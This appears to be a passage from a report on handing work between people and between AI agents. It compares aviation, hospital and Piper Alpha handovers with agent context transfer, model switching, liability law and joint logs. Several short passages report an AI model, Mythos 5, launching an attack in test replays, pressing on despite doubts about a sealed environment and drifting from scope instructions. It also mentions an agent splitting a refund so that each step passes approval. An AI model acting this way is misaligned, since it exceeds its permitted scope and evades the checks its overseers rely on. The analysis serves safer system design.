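Pilots use a much shorter exchange, only to settle who is flying. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995), guidance from the American aviation regulator, recommends it because misunderstandings about this, particularly between instructors and students, had caused numerous accidents. The instructor tells the student, "You have the flight controls." The student answers, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats the first sentence. The instructor should also look to check that the student has them.

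When control passes back, the student keeps flying until the instructor claims the controls. The protocol therefore allows a brief overlap to avoid a moment when nobody is flying. In an emergency, the instructor takes the controls and announces it without waiting for the student to offer them. *You have the flight controls*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, adds that both pilots should know who is not in control. The exchange doesn't cover altitude, fuel or weather, which the pilots have to discuss separately.

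### The missing valve on Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. The day shift had taken a standby pump out of service for maintenance. A safety valve was also missing from the pump's discharge pipe, and a metal plate covered the opening. That night the running pump failed, which threatened to shut down the whole platform. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the night shift knew the standby pump was out of service but believed the maintenance had not begun, so they started the pump. Flammable condensate leaked from the plate.

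*Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), a bulletin from the industry safety centre CCPS, says that the shift handover covered the pump but not the valve. The control room and maintenance logs did not mention the valve either. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history* says that the operators could not readily see the plate from near the pump.

The handover was one of many failures, including those in design, training and the permit system for maintenance work. The exact sequence of events is also uncertain. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, little physical evidence remained, and the public inquiry identified this leak only as the most likely cause of the first explosion.

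The night shift on Piper Alpha clearly had control, but did not know about the valve. Read-back would probably not have helped, because they could have repeated everything they had heard about the pump without learning about the valve. They needed a question about other open work on the same pipe, or a log that listed it.

| Practice | Content | Chance to question | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
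| I-PASS | Five headings prompt the sender | During the receiver's synthesis | Shown by the synthesis, though it does not settle who is in charge |
| Face-to-face update | Depends on what the two people raise | Its main strength | Taking the seat or headset |
| Read-back | Confirms what the sender said, but not what the sender left out | The sender can correct a mistake | Confirms receipt |
| Exchange of flight controls | None beyond who is flying | Very little | Its whole purpose |

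### The properties compared

Agents differ from people in ways that affect all three functions.

| Property | Between people | Between software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The sender retells the case from notes and memory | The harness can pass on every recorded word |
| Shared knowledge | Training and unwritten local practice | The same model has the same training, but not the other agent's case |
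| Sender's availability | Often unreachable after the shift | The harness can save the sender's context and consult it later |
| Questions | The receiver can ask and challenge | Depends on the model, its instructions and whether the harness lets it ask |
| Fatigue | Causes errors and is a reason to hand over | No tiredness, but a long context can weaken attention to instructions |
| Speed and number | Minutes, usually at a shift change or break | Often seconds, perhaps thousands a week |
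| Copies | One person continues | Several copies can continue from the same point |
| Noticing the transfer | Both people normally know | The receiver may get no sign of it |

### What exact copying gains

*Handoff Debt* gives some support to the view that copying makes software safer. KC and Budathoki interrupted a Qwen coding agent on 75 real software bugs, at up to three points in each task. A second agent then continued from the same files, with either no other context, the complete record of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed headings. Three receiving models each continued from all 181 interruption points under all four conditions.

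| Receiving model | Median logged events, files alone | With the complete record | Tasks solved, files alone | With the complete record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 | 41 | 46.4 per cent | 52.5 per cent |
| Gemma | 49 | 21 | 42.5 per cent | 49.2 per cent |
| Devstral | 175 | 73 | 34.3 per cent | 49.2 per cent |

An event is one action by the agent or one result from a tool. The complete record more than halved the number of events in each pairing. The two kinds of notes reduced it by only 20 to 46 per cent, but the first prompt was about 10,000 characters instead of 87,000. With either kind of notes, only Devstral solved significantly more tasks than it did with the files alone.

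The first row also shows that shared training gives the receiver little knowledge of a particular case. The sender and receiver were the same model, yet the receiver needed more than twice as many events when it had only the files. Two experienced supervisors at the retailer would have a similar problem, since both might know how to judge a refund, but the second could not know what the customer told the first by phone.

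Files were least informative when the first agent had begun a repair after a failed test. Without the record, the second agent could not tell what had failed or why the code had changed, and the median receiver needed 122 to 191 events, depending on the model. The loose plate on Piper Alpha posed a similar problem, since the receiver could see the equipment but not the unfinished work that made it unsafe to use.

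The overall solved rates make continuation look easier than it was, because at 61 of the 181 points the first agent had already fixed the bug and the second only had to avoid undoing the fix. At the 110 points where work remained and the first agent had not broken anything that worked before, receivers with the files alone solved 13.6 to 23.6 per cent. With the best form of context for each model, they solved 23.6 to 28.2 per cent. The record saved a good deal of effort, but the receivers still failed on most unfinished tasks.

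These results seem to conflict with the finding by Ganz and colleagues that a stronger model did better without a weaker model's history. The experiments differ in at least two ways that could matter. KC and Budathoki used three fairly small open models, so the receiver was not much stronger than the model it replaced. They also labelled the record as historical evidence and told the receiver to verify it, whereas the full-history interface in the study by Ganz and colleagues did not mark the change of model.

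Copying also preserves only what somebody recorded. Because both Piper Alpha logs omitted the valve, exact copies would have omitted it too. Patterson and colleagues mention a 1995 case in Tampa in which a surgeon amputated the wrong leg. A clerk had entered the wrong leg, and the handover from one nurse to the next did not mention the mistake. A perfect copy of the entry would have passed the error on. The same problem arises at the retailer if a supervisor promises a customer the full 260 euros by phone and never records the call.

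### When a different model reads the copy

Even a perfect copy can produce different behaviour in a different model. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model conduct a conversation up to the last turn and another model give the final answer. They tested every combination of nine models, with 200 conversations on each of two benchmarks, and calculated the effect of a switch as

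Δ(A→B) = average score of B after A − average score of B after its own earlier turns.

A negative value means B did worse with A's conversation than with its own. On Multi-IF, in which users add instructions over three turns, effects ranged from about −8 to +13 percentage points. GPT-5-nano gained 13 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had handled the first two turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nearly 8 points when GPT-5-nano had handled them. The score depends partly on how well the first model followed the early instructions, so not all of the 13 points reflect a better final turn.

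In CoQA, the other benchmark, models answer ten questions about a passage that stays in the context. DeepSeek-v3.2 still scored about 4.5 points lower on the last question when GPT-5-nano had answered the earlier ones. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that receiving models sometimes stay consistent with the earlier model's answers instead of going back to the passage. A refund agent could likewise repeat an earlier model's statement that the customer was owed 260 euros, even though the payment record showed the 90 euros already refunded.

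About a quarter of the switches between models had a statistically significant effect, and many of those effects were improvements. Switches among the three GPT-5 models made almost no difference on CoQA, which the researchers attribute to shared conventions. Shared conventions don't explain the results on Multi-IF, where GPT-5-nano gained about 10 points when it took over from either of the larger GPT-5 models. A retailer can't assume that two models from the same company are interchangeable halfway through a conversation.

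The researchers also tried to predict the effect of a switch from one number for each sender and one for each receiver:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + ε.

Here μ is the average effect of a switch, α is the effect of A's conversations on other models, β is the effect of other models' conversations on B, and ε is what remains for the particular pair. This equation explained 70 per cent of the variation on CoQA and 74 per cent on Multi-IF. The senders' α values were fairly similar across the two benchmarks (a correlation of about 0.6), but the receivers' β values were not (about 0.2), so a model that handles inherited conversations about a text well may handle inherited instructions badly. Before changing models, the retailer should replay old refund conversations through the new one, a test that Khraishi and colleagues recommend.

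Unlike people, software can avoid this problem by resuming with the same model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often models complied after pressure, and found no significant change when saved state was reloaded into the same model. Moving the state to another model changed compliance by 3.3 points between GLM and Gemma and by 2.5 points between Gemma and DeepSeek. The change between GLM and DeepSeek was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. These differences are small, and almost the same as the differences between the models' own compliance rates. For this kind of behaviour, testing the new model with the saved state would have predicted the change.

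### Asking, and having someone to ask

A person taking over can notice what the sender has stopped noticing. Patterson and colleagues describe 16 mission control handovers in which incoming staff asked 75 questions. Although these staff were trained for dangerous work, only eight of their questions tested for errors, for example by asking whether the sender knew something for sure. The others raised a topic, requested detail or confirmed understanding.

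An agent may accept a plausible brief without questioning it. Even if the refund subagent notices a gap, it may have no way to ask about it. If its only permitted outputs are "paid" and "failed", it has to report an uncertain case as one or the other. The harness should let it return the case with a question. Instructions matter too, as Sun and colleagues' authorisation prompt showed. But an agent also has to recognise what it doesn't know. The orchestrators that Srivastava and colleagues studied could interview the customer but sometimes failed to get the field names they needed.

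Software handoffs have an advantage when the receiver has a question afterward. In Patterson and colleagues' study, almost none of the outgoing staff could be reached after the handover. Mission control was unusual in scheduling an hour's overlap so that the outgoing controller could correct the incoming one's misunderstandings. The retailer can keep the sending agent's full record for as long as its privacy rules allow, and a later agent can search it. The record is a better source than a new explanation from the sending model, because such explanations are often unreliable.

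Questions still take time to answer. If 5 per cent of 10,000 weekly handoffs produced a question, supervisors would receive 500 a week. The harness should check the order and payment records first, and send a person only the questions it can't resolve from them.

### Fatigue and the number of transfers

Hospitals hand over patients partly because doctors need sleep. Shorter shifts reduce errors from fatigue but create more handovers, which can cause errors of their own. Starmer and colleagues suggest that hospitals could reduce both kinds of error by combining shorter hours with better handovers.

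An agent does not have to stop at the end of a shift, but instructions can become less effective during a long run, as reminders about scope did with Mythos 5. Compaction replaces the context with a shorter summary, much as a shift change brings in someone rested, but the summary may omit rules. The retailer can at least limit the number of handoffs by using fewer agents or keeping one model throughout a case.

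The number matters because small losses accumulate. If each transfer independently preserves a fact with probability 1 − p, the chance that it survives n transfers is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each transfer has a 2 per cent chance of losing a given fact, the fact has a 92 per cent chance of surviving four transfers, perhaps two days of shift changes, and a 67 per cent chance of surviving 20 transfers between agents. These figures are only illustrative, because real losses are not independent and an agent may recover the fact from a database. But they show why a failure rate that hospital staff would barely notice could be serious in an automated system.

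Speed also makes inspection easier. In the I-PASS trial, nurses judged the quality of handovers from a sample of 432 written documents and 207 recordings. Ordinary code can check every refund record for a missing price, approval or earlier payment before the next agent starts, though it can't replace the conversation that might have revealed the supervisor's promise on the phone.

### Copies and unnoticed transfers

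A harness can start two agents from the same saved history, and both may have valid permission to make payments. Handover protocols for people never had to address this problem, because one person can't continue a case as two separate people. Fencing tokens deal with part of it in software.

Copies of a model that share a history are also poor checks on one another. In replays of the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time. At that rate, a majority of five copies would almost always have chosen to attack. A fresh copy can do better if the mistake came from the history. Separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the outputs from its PyPI attack as real, although the original had rarely done so. If the retailer wants one agent to check another's refund, the checker should start from the order and payment records. If the fault may come from training,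 the checker should also be a different model.

People normally know that a handover has taken place because they can see the new person. A model that takes over another model's conversation may have only the text, with nothing to distinguish the earlier model's answers from its own. Ganz and colleagues got somewhat better results when they labelled the earlier work as another model's. Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each turn and monitoring the first turns after a switch. Labelling and recording take little effort. The label gives the receiving model a reason to check the earlier work, and the retailer can use the record to work out where to look if refunds start going wrong.

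### Which human practices carry over

The I-PASS headings work well for handoffs between software. A refund record can have required fields for the state of the case, open actions, and what to do if circumstances change, and code can reject a record with an empty field. Enforcing a format this way is easier than persuading hundreds of doctors to use a new one, though it doesn't make the entries true.

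Read-back needs more change. Between people, it catches misheard words, but software can confirm that text arrived intact without asking a model to repeat it. Repetition is also weak evidence of what a model will do. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 could acknowledge that the internet might be real and still go ahead. Similarly, a subagent that writes "I will not pay without approval" might still attempt the payment. A better test is to give the subagent a practice case in which the payment hasn't been approved, with the payment tool disabled, and record what it does.

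The flight-control exchange could cause a double refund if agents used it unchanged. In that exchange, the person giving up control keeps flying until the other person takes over, because an aircraft needs a pilot at every moment. A refund can wait, so Agent A should lose its permission before Agent B gains any, even if this leaves the case unattended for a minute. The payment system has to enforce the change, because a stalled agent can't confirm it. The visual check needs less adaptation. The harness should check who holds permission in the payment system rather than rely on either agent's statement.

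Two control-room habits need little change for software. Staff in all four settings finished short activities before transferring responsibility. The harness should avoid switching models or compacting the history between sending a payment and recording the result, when an incomplete account could lead the next agent to pay again. The second habit is walking the board. Before Agent B reads A's account of the coffee machine case, it should look up the price, the earlier refunds and any approval for itself. That would reveal the 90 euros even if A's account omitted them. It would not reveal the promise made by phone, just as looking at the pump did not reveal the missing valve. The supervisor therefore has to enter the promise in the case record before she goes home.

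## Who is responsible after a transfer

Suppose the supervisor goes home without recording that she promised the customer 260 euros. The next morning her colleague reads the file, sees 170 euros outstanding and pays that amount. The customer complains, and the retailer's manager asks who is responsible.

"Responsible" can mean three things. Responsibility for a task is the duty to see that it gets done. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit for what happened. Legal liability is an obligation that a court can enforce, usually to pay compensation. A transfer of control can shift any of these without shifting the others.

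| Transfer | Duty to do the task | Moral blame | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor goes off duty | Passes to her colleague | Stays with her for the missing promise, or with the retailer if it gave her nowhere to record it | Stays with the retailer |
| The retailer pays a vendor to run the agent | Passes largely to the vendor | Depends on what each of them knew and could change | The retailer usually still answers to the customer, and its contract may let it recover money from the vendor |
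| The agent sends a case to a supervisor who has eight seconds to decide | Passes to her | Tends to fall on her, although she had little chance to judge | Stays with the retailer |

### Who deserves the blame

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the general difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson proposed judging each person separately, rather than blaming the organisation as a whole or automatically blaming whoever is at the top. An official is responsible if her act or omission contributed to the outcome, unless she acted under compulsion or in ignorance, and ignorance does not excuse her if she should have known better.

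This test can leave no one responsible. The laboratory didn't know the retailer's rule, the programmer reasonably assumed that the payment tool added up earlier refunds, and the supervisor had eight seconds per case. Thompson's later essay *Designing Responsibility* (2017) partly addresses this problem by holding people responsible for how they design and oversee an organisation. At the retailer, that would be the manager who set the eight-second limit. This approach works less well when several companies each run a part of the system and nobody designed the whole.

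Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines also make responsibility harder to assign. People hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that learns from experience may act on rules that nobody wrote. Matthias concluded that if its makers cannot predict its behaviour even in principle, they cannot fairly be held responsible for it, and society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

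Critics reply that the retailer doesn't have to predict a particular mistake to be responsible for it, because it knows that language models sometimes break rules and connected one to its payment system anyway. This argument seems right for mistaken refunds, which anyone could foresee, but less convincing for a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Even then, the law can make the retailer pay without proof of fault, so the responsibility gap Matthias describes concerns blame more than compensation.

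Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the term for people who take the blame for a system they had little control over. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. The paper's main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots lost control after the autopilot disconnected. A supervisor who approves 260 euros in eight seconds could easily be blamed in the same way.

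But sometimes the nearest person did fail. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors brought no criminal case against Uber. She was at fault, but her share of the punishment is hard to justify given the company's part in the crash. Elish's concept is a good reason to re-examine such a case, but deciding how much blame is fair still requires knowing what the operator could see, how much time she had and what she could do.

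Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum use "handoff" in a wider sense in *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design* (2020). They compare two versions of a system, where a function has moved from one kind of actor to another, such as from a clerk to a program. They warn that the function can look unchanged while much else in the system changes. When a clerk decided refunds, a customer could ask her for a reason, and she could make an exception. Now that the agent decides them, perhaps nobody at the retailer has a duty to explain the decisions.

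Their analysis helps a designer find such unassigned duties but doesn't determine who should take them on. What it finds also depends on how the analyst describes the function. If the clerk's job was to pay valid refunds, the agent has replaced her, but if it was to treat customers fairly, part of the job is now unassigned.

### How the AI Act assigns duties

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act settles some of this by law. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the amended rules on when a deployer, or anyone else, takes on the provider's obligations. This happens if they:

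- put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the obligations differently;
- substantially modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
- change the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose the retailer bought its refund agent from a vendor and now has it rank applicants for customer-service jobs. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the retailer replaces the vendor as the provider of that specific system. The vendor still has to cooperate, which under the 2026 amendments can include supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the retailer access for testing.

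The vendor is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It could do this in its standard terms. The retailer would then have all of a provider's obligations but no right under this provision to the information it needs to meet them. A fair argument for the exception is that a vendor should not have to support a use it prohibited. But the job applicants bear the risk, and they had no say in the terms.

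Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, except for those supplying general-purpose models.

Article 26 covers organisations that remain deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The requirement for competence and authority partly protects against moral crumple zones, because an employer that gives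 an untrained supervisor eight seconds per case would have trouble showing it had complied.

The amendments postponed these obligations to December 2027 and August 2028, the same dates as for the information duties on high-risk systems.

### Product liability

The AI Act sets duties but gives an injured person no claim for compensation. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive provides one by treating software, including AI, as a product and making the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date.

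Several of its rules concern transfers. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. The original manufacturer remains liable after delivery for defects caused by updates it controls. If more than one company is liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so.

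A wrong refund would still fall outside the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, then withdrew it in 2025.

American courts disagree about whether software platforms are products. An August 2026 opinion piece in Observer describes a case that a mother brought against Character Technologies and Google after her son's death. The judge treated Character Technologies' chatbot app as a product for the claims about its design. She also held that the defendants owed users a duty of care, because they had created a foreseeable risk and could act to reduce it. The case settled in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed those rulings.

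### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision about a deployer's liability, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), also concerns a refund. It comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time. Air Canada did not give him the refund, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

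Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

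The airline remained liable after it moved the task of answering customers to software. The retailer should expect the same if its agent promises 260 euros in writing. However, the decision is weak legal authority, because a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts and Air Canada never explained why it thought it was not liable. The airline also gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not address whether a supplier might share the blame.

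The decision also shows how important records are. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on its terms and conditions but did not produce the relevant part, so that defence failed. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and the tribunal accepted the figure of about C$380 that an employee had given Moffatt by phone.

### Workday and the employers

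A California case tests whether a vendor can be liable for decisions its customers make with its software. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and that every employer rejected him. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Workday argued that federal employment law did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. The law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer, and Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Otherwise, she wrote, companies could escape liability by claiming that a function "has been handed over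 to someone else".

The judge tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, but the employers using it do not. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. In this report's terms, the vendor would have transferred the decision to the employers without the context it had.

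Judge Lin also limited when a vendor counts as an employer's agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. A vendor's liability therefore depends on how much of the decision its software makes. The laboratory behind the refund agent falls between the spreadsheet company and a vendor whose software helps decide whom to hire, since it supplies the model that makes the refund decisions but did not design it for refunds.

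The 2024 order decided only that the case could continue. At that stage the judge had to accept Mobley's factual allegations as true. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but left his claims of disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

No court has yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate or whether Workday actually acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she ruled in June 2026 that Workday must also face claims under California law, even from applicants outside California. Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, reports that the applicants asked for class status in September because suing individually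 would be too expensive and complex. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

The two sides disagree about where the decisions are made. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, the applicants describe one screening system that works the same way for every employer. Their experts found that Black applicants' rejection rates differed from the expected rates by more than 18 standard deviations. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for this, but the difference may still be small, because even a small difference can reach that level among millions of applicants. Workday replies that customers switch the features on and configure them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. The Spokesman-Review's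 *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* quotes the company as saying that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

### Why each party's log may settle nothing

To stay in the age group, an applicant has to show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Applicants saw only a rejection or silence, and Workday says they describe the same experience with the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as with the nearly 500 that had not. An applicant cannot tell from a rejection alone whether software or a recruiter was responsible. Some may not suspect that software was involved. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a French translation of a Reuters article,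 mentions this as one possible reason such lawsuits are rare.

Better logs would help, but logs that each company keeps for itself leave out the handoffs between companies. Observer describes a hypothetical chain in which one agent helps with a diagnosis, another writes the prescription, a third fills it, and a drone delivers the wrong medicine. Each company can at best produce a log of what its own system did. None of the logs shows what the diagnostic agent passed on, or what the pharmacy received and checked.

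The retailer could face this problem if an outside payment company ran the payment agent. Suppose the customer had mentioned that her old card was closed, but the money went to that card anyway.

| Retailer's log | Payment company's log |
|---|---|
| Customer reports that her card is closed | (no entry) |
| 09:14: refund request for 170 euros sent, with approval | 09:14: valid refund request for 170 euros received |
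| 09:15: refund confirmed | 09:15: 170 euros paid to the card on file |

Both logs are accurate, but neither shows whether the retailer left the closed card out of the request or the payment company ignored the warning. Each company can use its own log to argue that it did its job.

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that people authorise a task, agents act one operation at a time, and the harm appears only in the outcome. A log may contain 47 approvals without showing that anyone approved the result. For example, an agent that splits a 260-euro refund into two of 130 could produce a log in which every step was permitted, even if the full refund was not.

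### What a joint record would need

A joint record describes the transfer itself, and both sides keep the same copy. For the refund, it would have to contain:

- an identifier that both companies use for this transfer, and times from synchronised clocks;
- the exact message and attachments, with the versions of the model, prompt and returns policy behind them;
- the outcome the retailer wanted (170 euros in the customer's hands, and no more than 260 in total), along with the limits on the agent's authority and any unmet condition;
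- the receiver's answer, stating what it accepted, refused or asked about;
- what the receiver checked for itself before it acted;
- which duties passed and which stayed, such as who contacts the customer if a payment bounces.

The receiver has to accept the duty in its answer, because an automatic receipt only proves delivery. Software can accept a duty on the payment company's behalf only if the company has agreed in advance what acceptance commits it to. Both companies should sign the record digitally, so that neither can alter it unnoticed.

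The record also has to be kept long enough. Article 26 sets a minimum of six months, but the proposed classes in the Workday case cover six years of applications. Keeping every customer conversation for that long would create a privacy problem. The companies could instead delete the full text sooner and keep the rest of the record longer, but they would then be less able to settle a late dispute about wording.

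Companies have reasons not to keep such a record. Observer points out that a record that traces a handoff also shows who is to blame. Even if a company keeps a record, it may not have to disclose it. Law360's list of rulings in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* includes a June 2026 decision that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protects it.

Courts can hold a company's failure to produce evidence against it, as happened when Air Canada did not produce its own terms. The presumption in the Product Liability Directive has a similar effect. Large customers may act sooner by requiring such records in their contracts, as the Observer article predicts. Even a complete record would not settle every dispute. It could prove that the payment company received the note about the closed card, but a court would still have to decide whether an agent handling thousands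 of payments should have acted on it.

### One owner or several

Many handoff failures result from neglect, and the usual remedy is to name one owner. Observer recommends that each deployed system have a named person with authority to change it or shut it down. This person answers for the system as a manager answers for a team, without reading every message. At the retailer, a named owner would have been responsible for noticing when the supervisors' queue became suspiciously short, and could not have assumed that this was someone else's job.

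One owner can also be a single point of failure, since she may be ill, overworked or wrong. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can handle, to people who oversee agents. They leave the right number open because it depends on the task and on how serious mistakes would be. An owner with 300 agents and no time to investigate any of them is a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. And since she works for one company, she has no authority over another company's systems.

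Overlapping responsibility can help because a second party may catch what the first missed. If two checkers each independently catch a mistake with probability q, both miss it with probability (1 − q)². When q is 90 per cent, adding the second checker reduces the share of missed mistakes from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

But people may check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking too. If this lowers each checker's rate to r, two are worse than one when

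(1 − r)² > 1 − q, which is the same as r < 1 − √(1 − q).

When q is 90 per cent, the threshold is about 68 per cent. If both supervisors become less careful and fall below that level, the retailer pays for two checks and gets less protection than it had from one. The formula assumes that their mistakes are independent. If both read the same summary and it omits the earlier 90 euros, the second check adds almost nothing.

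John Darley and Bibb Latané showed how strong this effect can be in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Participants heard over an intercom what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought they alone could hear it, 85 per cent reported it before the recording ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. These were students in an unfamiliar emergency, and trained staff with assigned duties would probably do better. But two companies with separate logs have the same problem as the participants, who could not tell whether anyone else had already acted.

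When responsibilities overlap, each party is most likely to rely on the other if both have the same general duty, neither can see what the other has checked, and each expects the other to bear the consequences of a mistake. The first two conditions held in the security tests of 2026, when Anthropic and Irregular both assumed that the environment was sealed. Anthropic has accepted that it relied too heavily on that one safeguard.

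If two companies are both liable for a mistake, a customer can claim from either without working out which of them lost the information. This overlap protects her even if it does nothing to prevent the mistake. Whether it also improves prevention depends on whether one party controls the other. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted an earlier ruling that individual supervisors need not be liable for discrimination, because an employer that has to pay will correct its own staff's conduct. Employers allegedly have no such control over Workday's algorithms, so holding only the employers liable would put little pressure on the company that can change them.

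For the task itself, the retailer can combine the two views by naming one owner for each case and giving others separate checks. The supervisor on duty owns the coffee machine case until her colleague accepts it by name. Both may watch the case during the changeover, but only one should have permission to pay. The payment company uses its own records to check that refunds on the order never exceed its price, while the retailer checks that the money is going to the right customer and an open card. Each enters its result where the other can see it, and a missing entry stops the payment.
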